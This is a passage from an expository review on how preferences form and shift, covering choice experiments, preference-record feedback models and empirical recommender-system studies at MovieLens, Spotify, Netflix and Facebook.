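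Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student can easily say that a cat on a poster is funny, but may struggle to say what she likes about a Monet. She then chooses based on the reasons she could state. Later those reasons matter less to her and her earlier taste returns, but she still has the cat poster.

The same thing could happen to a preference summary. If the assistant asks the host why she likes lentil stew, she can easily answer that it is cheap and quick. Its smell on a cold evening is harder to describe and less likely to be recorded. The assistant may then suggest other cheap, quick dinners that lack what she enjoyed, and weeks later she might find its suggestions disappointing even though she answered honestly.

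### Choosing again

The most obvious way to settle an unsettled preference is to choose repeatedly. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 39 students make 12 choices among microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. The students then rated every oven, and a choice counted as inconsistent if the student had passed over an oven she later rated higher. Inconsistent choices fell from 60% in the first half of the session to 49% in the second. The students also chose faster and became surer of how much each feature mattered to them.

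The improvement may be partly due to timing, since the later choices were made closer to the final ratings. An inconsistency rate of 49% is also still high, given that participants had just spent a session thinking about microwaves.

A second experiment compared kinds of practice, using unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and payment. Each of 84 students began by reading about the noises, hearing them, making easy choices or making hard ones. In an easy choice, the two noises differed only in payment. In a hard choice, the students had to give up one advantage to get another. Everyone then chose between all 45 possible pairs of ten new noises. The students who had begun with easy choices were more confident than those who had begun with hard ones, but no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely interpret their results as showing that hard choices make preferences more stable, but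 the overall differences in inconsistency between the groups they compared were not statistically significant. The result for confidence is firmer, and it counts against using a user's confidence as a sign that her preference is settled.

People who choose consistently within one set of options may not do so in another. In 2008 On Amir and Jonathan Levav had people choose repeatedly in different contexts and then changed the context. Some sets included a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others but not the rest. A decoy makes the option that beats it look attractive, so people can choose that option every time without deciding how much they care about price or quality. People who practised with a decoy chose consistently while it was there, but less consistently when the set changed. People who had practised on pairs without a decoy, and so had to weigh one quality against another,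 chose more consistently in the new context. Amir and Levav concluded that the people given decoys had learned how to choose from that kind of set, while the others had learned something about what they wanted.

A choice history can't easily distinguish the two. If an app always lists lentil stew beside a more expensive, blander lentil soup, the host may pick the stew ten times in a row because it is better than the soup. Those choices are weak evidence of whether she would pick the stew over roast chicken, even though they look like a strong preference for stew. Anyone who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will misread the record.

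### Does choosing a thing make people like it more?

Repeating a choice might also make a person like what she chose more. The standard test is the *free-choice paradigm*, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. In his study, women rated household products such as toasters, chose one of two to take home, and then rated everything again. On average, ratings of the chosen product rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, a change known as spreading. For half a century, psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. They usually attributed it to dissonance, the discomfort of giving up something attractive.

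*When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) raises substantial doubts about the essay experiments that once supported that explanation. Those doubts do not necessarily apply to the free-choice experiments, which have a different flaw.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen published a proof that spreading can appear even when nobody's preferences change. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much a person likes something, and her choice gives the experimenter further information about it. A small example shows the problem. Suppose that each rating comes out one point above or one point below a person's true liking, with equal chance, and that true likings of 5 and 7 are equally common. A rating of 6 could then come from either. Now take 100 people who rate both a toaster and a coffee maker 6. On average:

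- 25 of them truly like both at 5
- 50 truly like one at 5 and the other at 7
- 25 truly like both at 7

Everyone takes the product she truly likes more, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally. Then everyone rates both again, with fresh errors that average out across the group:

Chosen product: 0.25 × 5 + 0.50 × 7 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.5

Rejected product: 0.25 × 5 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.5

The chosen product's rating has risen by half a point and the rejected product's has fallen by half a point, although nobody's liking for either product has changed. The 50 people in the middle group liked one product more all along, but the first ratings did not show this. The experimenter found it out by sorting the products into chosen and rejected.

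One remedy is to have people rate both products twice before they choose. In the example, the second ratings would still average 6.5 and 5.5 once the experimenter had sorted them by the later choice. A choice can't have changed ratings that people gave before making it, so any spread in this order is an artefact. Chen and Risen tested a group in this order and found a spread. Researchers can therefore subtract the spread in the rate-rate-choose order from the spread in the usual order and attribute only the remainder to choosing.

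Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi later found a mistake in Chen and Risen's proof. They constructed a case that meets all its assumptions but in which spreading need not occur, so the artefact is not inevitable. It can still occur, as the example shows, and it did occur in the rate-rate-choose group. The older experiments lack that comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of their spreading was real.

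Studies that avoid this artefact suggest that choosing itself affects preferences. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined just over 40 such experiments and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of these experiments use choices that cannot reveal an existing preference. In one, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that would supposedly flash on a screen too briefly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless characters. People still rated a destination more highly after learning that they had "chosen" it. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice for them.

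### How quickly a shift fades

A preference may change while a person is still deciding. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked students to rate features of jobs and then consider two job offers with those features. One job had better pay and more holiday, while the other had a shorter commute and a private office instead of a cubicle. The students' ratings shifted to favour the job they went on to choose. Among those who chose the better-paid job, much of the shift happened while they were waiting for news and had been told not to decide yet. People seem to make a close decision easier by exaggerating the advantages of one side.

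In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) then tested how long the exaggeration lasts. They had 28 students rate the features before seeing the offers, just after choosing, and a week later. The average score on a combined measure of how far the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from 0.41 to 0.95, then fell to 0.10. The last figure did not differ significantly from the first.

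In a second experiment, 82 students made two such decisions and rated the features again within about 15 minutes of the first and 10 minutes of the second. In three of the four groups of choosers, the ratings had already returned to about where they started. In the fourth, which chose the better-paid job in the first decision, the ratings favoured that job as much after the delay as at the moment of choice. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

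Students' ratings of how important each feature was also returned less fully to their starting values. The rated importance of the chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.8 a week later. With 28 students, finding no significant difference from the starting point doesn't rule out a modest lasting change. The jobs were imaginary, and before the final ratings the students learned that both companies had left the state, so they had no reason to keep defending their choice.

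Other evidence suggests that some effects of choosing last much longer. In 2012 Sharot and colleagues reported that people who had chosen between holiday destinations still rated the chosen ones more highly two and a half to three years later, but only if they had made the choices themselves. The two findings may be compatible, because Simon and colleagues measured how much people valued a cubicle or a short commute in general, while Sharot and colleagues measured how much people liked the particular thing they had picked. Choosing Greece could make a person like Greece more for years without making her care more about beaches.

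Memory may also be part of the answer. In 2014 Moti Salti and colleagues used the corrected design and found that choosing changed people's ratings only for choices they could remember. This doesn't prove that remembering makes the change last, since people may just remember the choices they care most about. But it is what one would expect if reminders helped the change last, and a preference record is a very reliable reminder.

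### What a record might keep alive

Simon and colleagues regard the fading of these shifts as useful because it lets people make close decisions without tying themselves to exaggerated opinions the next time. They suggest that shifts may last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as when a driver who regrets buying a car thinks about it every time they buy petrol.

A preference record could make many more decisions like that. Suppose the host normally cares a little about eating less meat, say 1 on a scale from −5 to 5. While choosing the stew she talks herself up to 3, and the assistant notes that she "cares about eating less meat". An hour later she is back at 1, but the note still describes her as she was at 3, and she or the assistant may consult it whenever dinner comes up. The argument that the record could then keep her at 3 has four premises, and the evidence for them is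 uneven:

1. *Choosing, describing or explaining can shift a preference.* Researchers have tested this directly. The effect of choosing survives correction for the artefact, while the effect of merely being asked is small and may be zero.
2. *Without a reminder, some of these shifts fade.* Simon and colleagues tested this with small groups and imaginary jobs, and the telephone calls about the posters point the same way. Sharot's holiday ratings show that not every shift fades.
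3. *A record stores the shifted preference and brings it back later.* This depends on the design of the record. It is true of a note that an assistant writes during a decision and supplies to itself afterwards. It is much less true of one that averages many answers from different days.
4. *Meeting the stored preference again renews the shift.* No experiment described here tests this. The nearest evidence is Salti's finding about remembered choices, and the political attitudes that lasted a week after people had argued for answers they never gave.

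If all four hold, the record caused the host's preference to last, because she would otherwise have drifted back to 1. This could happen even if the note accurately described her at the moment she chose.

The fourth premise is the weak one, because the host might read that she "cares about eating less meat", think "not that much", and forget it. This is probably more likely when she knows the subject well. Morwitz et al. found that questions had less effect on people who knew the product, and Simon and colleagues expect lasting shifts mainly when people meet features that are new to them. To use their example, a first-time parent comparing pushchairs may learn what she wants by making the decision, and the record would then preserve a discovery of the kind Plott had in mind.

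A small change to the job experiment would test the premise. After everyone had chosen, the researchers would store a sentence about what each student valued. Every day for the next week, a random half of the students would see their own sentence, and the other half would see a sentence about something else. If ratings stayed near their peak in the first group but returned to their starting level in the second, the reminder would have preserved the shift. To check that students weren't merely repeating what they had read, the researchers should collect the final ratings with no sentence in view and also have some students choose between new jobs.

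### Notes the user did not write

Most experiments on stating a preference involve people who did something themselves. Deutsch and Gerard's participants wrote their own judgments. Higgins and Rholes's students changed their opinions only if they had composed a description, and Sharot's changed theirs only if they believed they had made the choice. An assistant usually writes its notes without being asked, and the user may not know that a note exists, so she has made no statement that she could later feel bound by.

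If the host finds "prefers vegetarian cooking" in her settings, she can dismiss it as somebody else's mistake and delete it, but if she had typed "I'm mostly vegetarian these days" herself, deleting it would mean admitting that she had changed her mind or had never quite meant it. Other things being equal, the line she wrote herself should influence her more.

Other things may not be equal, because a person is more likely to remember when and why she wrote a sentence than how a note she has never seen came about. The host might remember typing her line in the week of the lentils and discount it for that reason. The advertising studies also found that people sometimes accept an inferred description as evidence about themselves. They can do so without feeling committed to anything. An assistant can also act on a note whether or not the user feels bound by it.

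The difference also narrows once the assistant involves her. If it shows her the note and asks whether it is right, tapping "yes" is about as small an act as answering a survey question, and the trials of asking suggest that it will change little. If it invites her to rewrite the note in her own words and say why, she will describe herself and look for reasons that are easy to put into words. That may well make the note more accurate, but it would also give her a statement of her own to stay consistent with.

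## Feedback between a record and a user's choices

Reading a record or rating a dish once may change a person's preference very little. But a service uses its record repeatedly, which can create a *feedback loop* in which the record shapes what the user sees and does, and her behaviour then updates the record. Whether small effects add up over many cycles depends on how quickly the record and the user each adapt to the other.

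### A model with two equations

A simple model shows how the effects could add up. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about real users. Suppose the host would give lentil stew 3.0 stars with nothing on the screen, but after her friend's visit her recipe app predicts 4.5. In each round she sees the prediction, eats the stew and rates it. Let v be her preference and r the record, which is also the score on the screen. Her report follows the earlier formula for anchored ratings, with w as the strength of the score's pull:

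report = (1 − w)v + wr

The app then moves its record a fraction a of the way towards her report. Meanwhile her preference moves a fraction b of the way towards the record:

change in r = a(report − r) = a(1 − w)(v − r)

change in v = b(r − v)

If we multiply the change in r by b and the change in v by a(1 − w), the two products add up to zero. The quantity br + a(1 − w)v therefore stays the same in every round. The record and the preference approach each other until they meet, and if they started at r₀ and v₀, they must meet at

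(br₀ + a(1 − w)v₀) / (b + a(1 − w))

The user's preference and the record meet at a weighted average of their starting points. The faster she adapts to the record, the closer that average is to the record's original error.

Let a be 0.3 and w be 0.4. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reports a value close to this w: ratings move 0.35 stars for each star of error in the displayed rating. In the first round, the host reports 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.6 stars, and the record falls from 4.5 to 4.5 − 0.3 × (4.5 − 3.6) = 4.23.

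If b is 0, her preference never moves and the record eventually returns to 3.0. Anchoring slows this correction, so the record takes 14 rounds to come within a tenth of a star of her preference, compared with 8 if she ignored the score. If b is 0.05, her preference and the record both settle at (0.05 × 4.5 + 0.18 × 3.0) / 0.23, or about 3.33.

| Round | Record if b = 0 | Record if b = 0.05 | Preference if b = 0.05 |
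|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 3.21 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| 20 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 3.32 |

With b at 0, the record and her reports are too high for a while, but her preference stays at 3.0, so this is distortion, and it fades. With b at 0.05, the distortion also fades, but partly because her preference has risen toward the record. Her preference would still be 3.0 without the record, so the record has raised it by a third of a star. By round 20, the record is accurate to within a few hundredths of a star in both cases.

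Anchoring does more harm when preferences can move. If the host ignored the score while rating but her preference still followed it at b = 0.05, the score and her preference would settle at about 3.21 instead of 3.33. Anchored reports slow the correction of the wrong score, so it has longer to shift her preference.

Nobody knows a realistic value for b. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly measured the immediate bias in ratings and have rarely checked whether it lasts. The model also leaves out any tendency for the host to return to her old taste. If her preference also moved back towards 3.0 by 1% of the remaining distance each round, both it and the record would eventually end up at 3.0. The record would only slow the return, with the shift taking about 89 rounds to halve, compared with 69 if she never saw the score.

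### Dishes that never appear

In the model, the host rates the stew in every round. Many systems, however, show people only the items that the system scores highly. People's ratings can then correct a score that is too high, but an item whose score is too low gets no ratings. Suppose the host would give roast chicken 4.5 stars, but the app's score for it is 2.0 and the app suggests only dishes that score above 3. The app never suggests chicken, so she never rates it and its score stays at 2.0.

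Statisticians describe such data as *missing not at random*, because the missing answers differ systematically from the recorded ones. Adomavicius and colleagues stress that not clicking on an item doesn't show a lack of interest, since the user may not have known about it. They add that counting missing ratings as dislikes can improve a system's measured performance, but can also favour systems that follow popularity over individual taste.

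One remedy, *inverse propensity scoring*, divides each rating's weight by the probability of observing it. If the host had a one-in-ten chance of rating a dish, her rating counts ten times. This can't help when the chance is zero, because there is no rating to weight, so the app has to show some low-scoring dishes too, which designers call exploration. With the same a and w as before, if the app showed her the chicken at random in one round out of twenty, the average error would halve in about 77 rounds, compared with under four for a dish she rates every round.

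The host already knows she likes roast chicken and can cook it without the app, so the low score distorts only her record. But if she would have loved a Malaysian noodle soup she has never tried, and the app never shows it to her, she may never form that preference. Her ranking of dinners then differs from the one she would have had without the record, which counts as manufacture even though the app hasn't persuaded her of anything.

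### Simulations in which tastes stay fixed

Real recommenders handle many items at once and use ratings of some to predict ratings of others, so bias in one rating can spread to others. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, simulated a system that learns from ratings biased by its own predictions. Over time its predictions became less accurate, and users consumed less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionate damage. This is worse than the slow recovery in the two-equation model with b at 0, presumably because a real system keeps making new errors while it corrects old ones.

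Behaviour can also converge when nobody's taste changes and nobody misreports anything. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed taste. The users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good.

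Chaney and her co-authors measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. They paired each user with the one most similar according to the system, then compared the result with that of an ideal recommender based on users' true tastes. When the systems were retrained after every step, all except one that recommended at random made users more alike than the ideal did, without making them better off. Someone who saw only the logs might have concluded that the users' tastes had converged.

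The size and even the direction of this result depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the system's estimates. With this change to one line of code out of hundreds, two of the main algorithms made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. In support of the original finding, Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random and still found extra similarity under every system except the one that made random recommendations.

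### Simulations in which tastes change

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume that every recommendation changes a user's interests. In their leading example, a user's interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it and doesn't click. Greater interest makes the next click more likely, which creates a feedback loop. They call the loop degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that a user with high interest always has some chance of becoming more interested, that a user with low interest has some chance of becoming less interested, and that the item keeps appearing.

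They then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five at a time. Every system except a random one soon narrowed its recommendations to the same few items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed with them. Random recommendations also pushed the user's interests to extremes, but much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item appeared too often.

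In the two-equation model, by contrast, the host's preference stops changing once it matches the record. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler case, in which interest changes each round by k times its current level plus a constant. If k is positive, interest usually grows without limit, but if k lies between −2 and 0, it settles. The gap between the host's record and her preference follows the same rule with k = −0.23, so it closes. Whether interest grows without limit therefore depends on an assumption about people that neither model tests. Endless growth is hard to believe for dinners, because most people get bored of a dish like lentils if they eat it repeatedly.

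Other models make different assumptions about users. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) study interests that narrow towards whatever the system recommends. According to Facebook (2021), where some of these researchers worked, this amplification occurs only for certain kinds of user behaviour. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a system that treats tastes as fixed while its suggestions change them. The less the system explores, the more it can polarise its users, although under some conditions it still learns what they like. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users notice that their opinions may drift and can refuse recommendations to limit the drift. A host who reads her settings critically resembles these users more than those in the other models.

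### Predicting a shift and penalising it

A designer could try to learn from past behaviour how people's preferences change, instead of specifying this by hand. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on the lists users saw and the items they picked. The model estimates each user's current preferences by finding the ones that would make her next choice likely. It can then simulate how her preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.

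To identify unwanted shifts, Carroll and his co-authors compared the predicted preferences with two sets they considered relatively safe: the user's initial preferences, and those she would develop if the system recommended items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, but imperfectly. If interests respond to exposure as Jiang and colleagues assume, random recommendations change preferences too.

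They tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that they expected the system to satisfy easily. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement alone. Another also had to choose items that would appeal to the users' initial preferences and to the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. Higher scores are better:

| Preferences used to score the recommended items | Engagement alone | With the safeguards |
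|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimized only for engagement satisfied its users' changed preferences, but would have given them nothing of value judged by their initial preferences. The safeguards largely prevented this, though they reduced engagement by about 30%. They still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, without access to the rules that the simulated users followed.

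The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which steering users helped the recommender, because some preferences made users more predictable. The results show that the method can detect and reduce steering there, but they don't show that real recommenders steer people this way. The method also requires designers to assume how preferences lead to choices. If that assumption is wrong, designers may mistake a change in how someone chooses for a change in what she likes.

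### Models that use real histories

Recent work uses more real data but does not measure changes in preferences. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices, varying how often people took recommendations, from never to always.

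At the end of the two years, the simulated listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. But listening became more concentrated over time at every level of reliance, even among listeners who never took a recommendation, so following recommendations can't be the whole explanation. When the listeners chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered came from their own past favourites, so the simulation's design probably produced some of the narrowing.

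*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model to the choices of about two million American Netflix users over 35 days. The model treats each choice as the result of the viewer's taste for a title, a bonus if Netflix recommended it, and chance. It estimates taste from everything the person has watched, so a viewer's taste in the model can change from day to day.

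Netflix recommends titles to people who are already likely to watch them, which makes it hard to measure how much the recommendation itself increases viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people about whom the recommender had the same information but who were shown different titles because of its random exploration. They checked their model against an experiment that changed how often different kinds of title appeared, in eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86.

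For a typical recommended title, the recommendation roughly tripled the chance that an average user would watch it. The people Netflix chose to show the title to watched it more often than average users without the recommendation. The researchers split this gap into three parts. About 51% existed because the chosen people were more likely to watch the title anyway, 7% came from the effect that a recommendation has on anybody, and 42% came from the chosen people's stronger response to it. Someone who read the logs without separating these parts would attribute the whole gap to the recommendation.

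These figures describe what people watched while the recommendation was on the screen. They don't show whether anyone's taste was different afterwards.

### Why logs rarely settle the question

If an app's log shows that a user cooked lentil stew once in January and every week by June, her taste may have changed, the app may have shown her the stew more often, or the app may have gradually detected a taste she already had. Chaney and colleagues describe preferences as a confounding factor because they affect both what the system recommends and what the user does. They urge platforms to record what they recommend as well as what people choose.

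Many logs don't allow that comparison. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined six months of data from a news app whose users state their interests when they join and can edit them later. The recommendation logs omitted some of the articles the app displayed, and the app kept only each user's current profile. If a user's profile lists "climate" and she reads about the climate, nobody can tell from these data whether she edited the profile before or after her reading changed.

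More complete logs would still not settle why people who chose something yesterday tend to choose it again today. Either yesterday's choice changed them, or both choices reflect a stable taste. Economists have studied this problem since James Heckman's work in the 1980s. Zielnicki and his co-authors acknowledge it, but say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the two explanations. The changing taste in their model is a good summary of what a person will probably watch next, whichever explanation is right.

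In the two-equation model, a record that changes a user's preference can produce the same log as one that doesn't. For the host whose preference rises from 3.0 to 3.33, w is 0.4 and b is 0.05. Suppose another woman's preference is 3.33 from the start and never moves, and she is less susceptible to the displayed score, with w at about 0.23. If both begin with a record of 4.5, both report 3.6 stars in the first round and 3.54 in the second, and every later rating and displayed score is also identical. No analysis of their logs could reveal that the record created part of the first woman's preference but none of the second's.

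The app could tell the two women apart by hiding the score and asking for a rating, but only if it asked early. At the start the host would say 3.0 and the other woman 3.33, but after twenty rounds both would say about 3.3.

An experimenter could also vary the record itself. If the app had started the host at 1.5 stars instead of 4.5, she would have settled at about 2.67 instead of 3.33, while the other woman would have ended at 3.33 either way. The experimenter could assign high and low starting scores at random and later hide them. If the two groups still rated the dish differently, the record would have changed more than their reports.

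## Tastes of users in long-running recommender systems

Film, music and social media services have kept preference records on some people for years. But studies of these services rarely measure preferences. Most measure *exposure* (what the service displayed) or *behaviour* (what people watched, played or followed). A few measure *beliefs*, such as how much people expect to like a film. If the host's recipe app shows her more lentil dishes and she cooks them, her exposure and behaviour have changed, but her preference may not have.

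### Film ratings over several years

The University of Minnesota has run MovieLens, the film site whose users' ratings moved towards skewed predictions, since the 1990s. In 2014 a team there tested whether the site created a *filter bubble*, Eli Pariser's term for personalisation that cuts people off from varied content (Nguyen, 2014). The team divided each user's ratings into blocks of ten. It left out the first 15 ratings, which are for films the site selects to learn a new user's tastes, and ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. It compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

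Over time, the films people rated became more alike in both groups, but the change was smaller among those who took recommendations. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) also reports that the recommendations themselves narrowed slightly, and that people who took them rated films more highly. Rystrøm, in *Empirical Insights into Preference Manipulation*, describes the narrowing as significant but small, and repeats an earlier criticism that the comparison leaves out users between the two extremes.

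The users decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so the groups may have differed from the start. Someone with broad tastes, for example, may find more to like in a list of suggestions. Both groups also had preference records, because people who ignored the recommendations still rated films and MovieLens used those ratings to predict what they would like.

Nguyen suggests that narrowing happens naturally as preferences develop, but behaviour can narrow while tastes stay the same. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduced the pattern with simulated users who were unsure what they would enjoy. These users learned something about similar films from each film they watched, so they tended to stay with what they knew. Recommendations reduced the narrowing of each user's viewing but made different users' viewing more alike.

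In later MovieLens data, people's favourite genres seem stable. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined 24,812 people who gave all their ratings between 2015 and 2018. About 90% of a typical user's first 15 ratings went to films in her three favourite genres, as did 73% to 75% of her last 15.

However, 49% of these people gave all their ratings in one day, and about 86% finished within five days, so most people's first and last ratings were only hours or days apart. MovieLens also asks new users which groups of films they like and offers them matching films, which helped produce the early concentration. The fall from 90% to about 74% is also hard to interpret, because Fan and colleagues identified each person's favourite genres from that person's first 15 ratings. Those ratings would fit the genres better than later ones even if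 the person's taste never changed.

These rating habits also affect how widely Nguyen's result applies. If people used the site the same way in earlier years, dropping everyone's first three months would have removed most users and left an unusually loyal minority.

By contrast, a 2020 observational study by Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify listeners who relied more on algorithmic recommendations heard less varied music. Listeners whose habits became more varied had shifted towards choosing for themselves. Again, people decide how much to rely on recommendations. Someone with broad tastes who wants quiet music while she works may let Spotify choose and hear similar songs all day.

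### Random assignment at Spotify and Netflix

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning Spotify users to receive either podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to or podcasts that were popular in their demographic group.

Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90% on average. They reduced the diversity of each person's streams by 11.51%, but increased diversity across all users by 5.96%, meaning that listeners differed more from one another.

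This is consistent with the MovieLens finding that people who took recommendations narrowed less. Nguyen's team compared people who took personalised recommendations with people who chose for themselves, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with popular ones. A list of popular podcasts may take a listener further from her habits than her own choices or a personalised list would.

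The experiment also affected streams from parts of the app that it had not directly changed. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations can influence what people later choose to play on their own. This effect is the closest of the Spotify results to evidence of a changed taste, because people were acting outside the recommendations that the researchers had altered. But a listener who discovers a history podcast may return to it because she now knows it exists, without liking history any more than before. Other parts of the app may also have used listeners' new streams to suggest similar shows, creating a feedback loop.

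*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at Netflix, with 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement to the algorithm as Netflix released it. None of the improvements was designed to promote titles of any particular popularity.

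The improved recommender moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles, with little change for the most obscure. Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%. A standard index of concentration, the sum of every title's squared share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The larger fall for recommendations suggests that viewers only partly followed the recommender.

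Netflix also asks viewers for a thumbs up or thumbs down, which is the experiment's most direct measure of liking. People with the improved recommender gave 0.57% more thumbs up in total, but gave them to a slightly smaller share of their plays. Aridor and colleagues think the share may have fallen because the recommender led people to play additional titles that appealed to them less. These ratings show whether someone liked what she watched, but not whether she would have liked it less, or wanted something else, had Netflix never recommended it.

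The experiment is therefore evidence against the simple view that better recommendations push everybody towards the same few hits. It provides little evidence about whether tastes changed, because people with fixed tastes would also watch a wider range of titles if Netflix became better at finding ones that suited them.

### Showing a film and changing beliefs about it

The economist Guy Aridor, who worked on both the narrowing simulation and the Netflix experiment, ran a field experiment on MovieLens in 2021 with four colleagues. They wanted to know whether a recommendation works by bringing a film to a person's attention or by changing how much she expects to like it.

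For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into sets of three with similar predictions. Within each set, they randomly assigned one film that the site could recommend, one that it could only show in a survey, and one that it would leave out of both. The survey showed each film's title and poster and asked users how they would rate it and how sure they were. It also included films from the recommendation group, so the researchers could compare beliefs about films that the site had and hadn't recommended.

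The main analysis covers 1,006 people. The following figures are for sets in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the recommendations:

| Treatment of the film | Newly watched (stricter measure) | Rated on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of both | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The stricter measure relies on approximate viewing dates and whether the person had earlier marked the film as unseen. The looser measure counts any new rating, so it may include favourites people had already seen and were reminded to rate by the survey. On the stricter measure, showing a film in the survey added 0.2 percentage points to the chance that someone watched it, and recommending it added another 1.8. The survey also asked people to predict their reaction, so its small effect is consistent with the small effects of asking people about their intentions.

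Some of the remaining 1.8 points may come from exposure. A recommended film could appear at the top of the homepage on several visits, while the survey was designed to ask about most films only once or twice. The experiment therefore separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a brief showing more cleanly than it separates the effect of information from that of repetition.

The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on viewing. Recommending a film had no clear average effect on how much people expected to like it. Among people who had been least sure, it moved expectations about 0.05 of a star closer to the site's prediction. This analysis could include only films people had not yet watched, so it leaves out anyone the recommendation had already persuaded to watch. Recommendations also prompted people to find out more, raising the share who opened a film's details page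 from 1.2% to about 5.7%. Including a film in the survey had no such effect.

In Jeffrey's terms, the researchers measured something close to P, people's beliefs about what they would enjoy, and not u, how much they value it. A recommendation that changes someone's ranking of films by changing her beliefs still manufactures a preference, but it doesn't change what she wants from a film.

Watching a film also changed what people believed about similar films, but receiving a recommendation alone did not. This supports the explanation of narrowing in the earlier simulation, since people learn most about the kinds of film they already watch. A recommender can also influence later choices this way without further persuasion. For example, someone who watches her first Korean thriller because of a recommendation is then less uncertain about the next one.

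The researchers continued to collect users' beliefs about films on MovieLens from March 2023 to May 2024. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) point out that such data can show whether a person avoids a film because she knows she dislikes the type or because she is unsure about it. A rating history includes neither kind of film. They also warn that people choose whether to answer, and that their answers cover only part of the catalogue.

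### Switching off a feed's algorithm

Social media experiments come closer to measuring preferences because researchers can survey people about their political opinions as well as observe their behavior. A political opinion is partly a belief about facts, but it can also be a ranking, for example of which problems a government should tackle first.

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academic researchers to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

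Two related experiments, also published in 2023, changed the content of Facebook feeds more directly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation or other attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed posts that other users had reshared. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about recent events, but their opinions did not clearly shift either.

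Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the election period, which reduced misinformation in the feed. The comparison group may therefore have seen less misinformation than the ranked feed usually shows. This weakens conclusions about Facebook's normal algorithm, but it doesn't explain why a large reduction in like-minded posts had so little effect.

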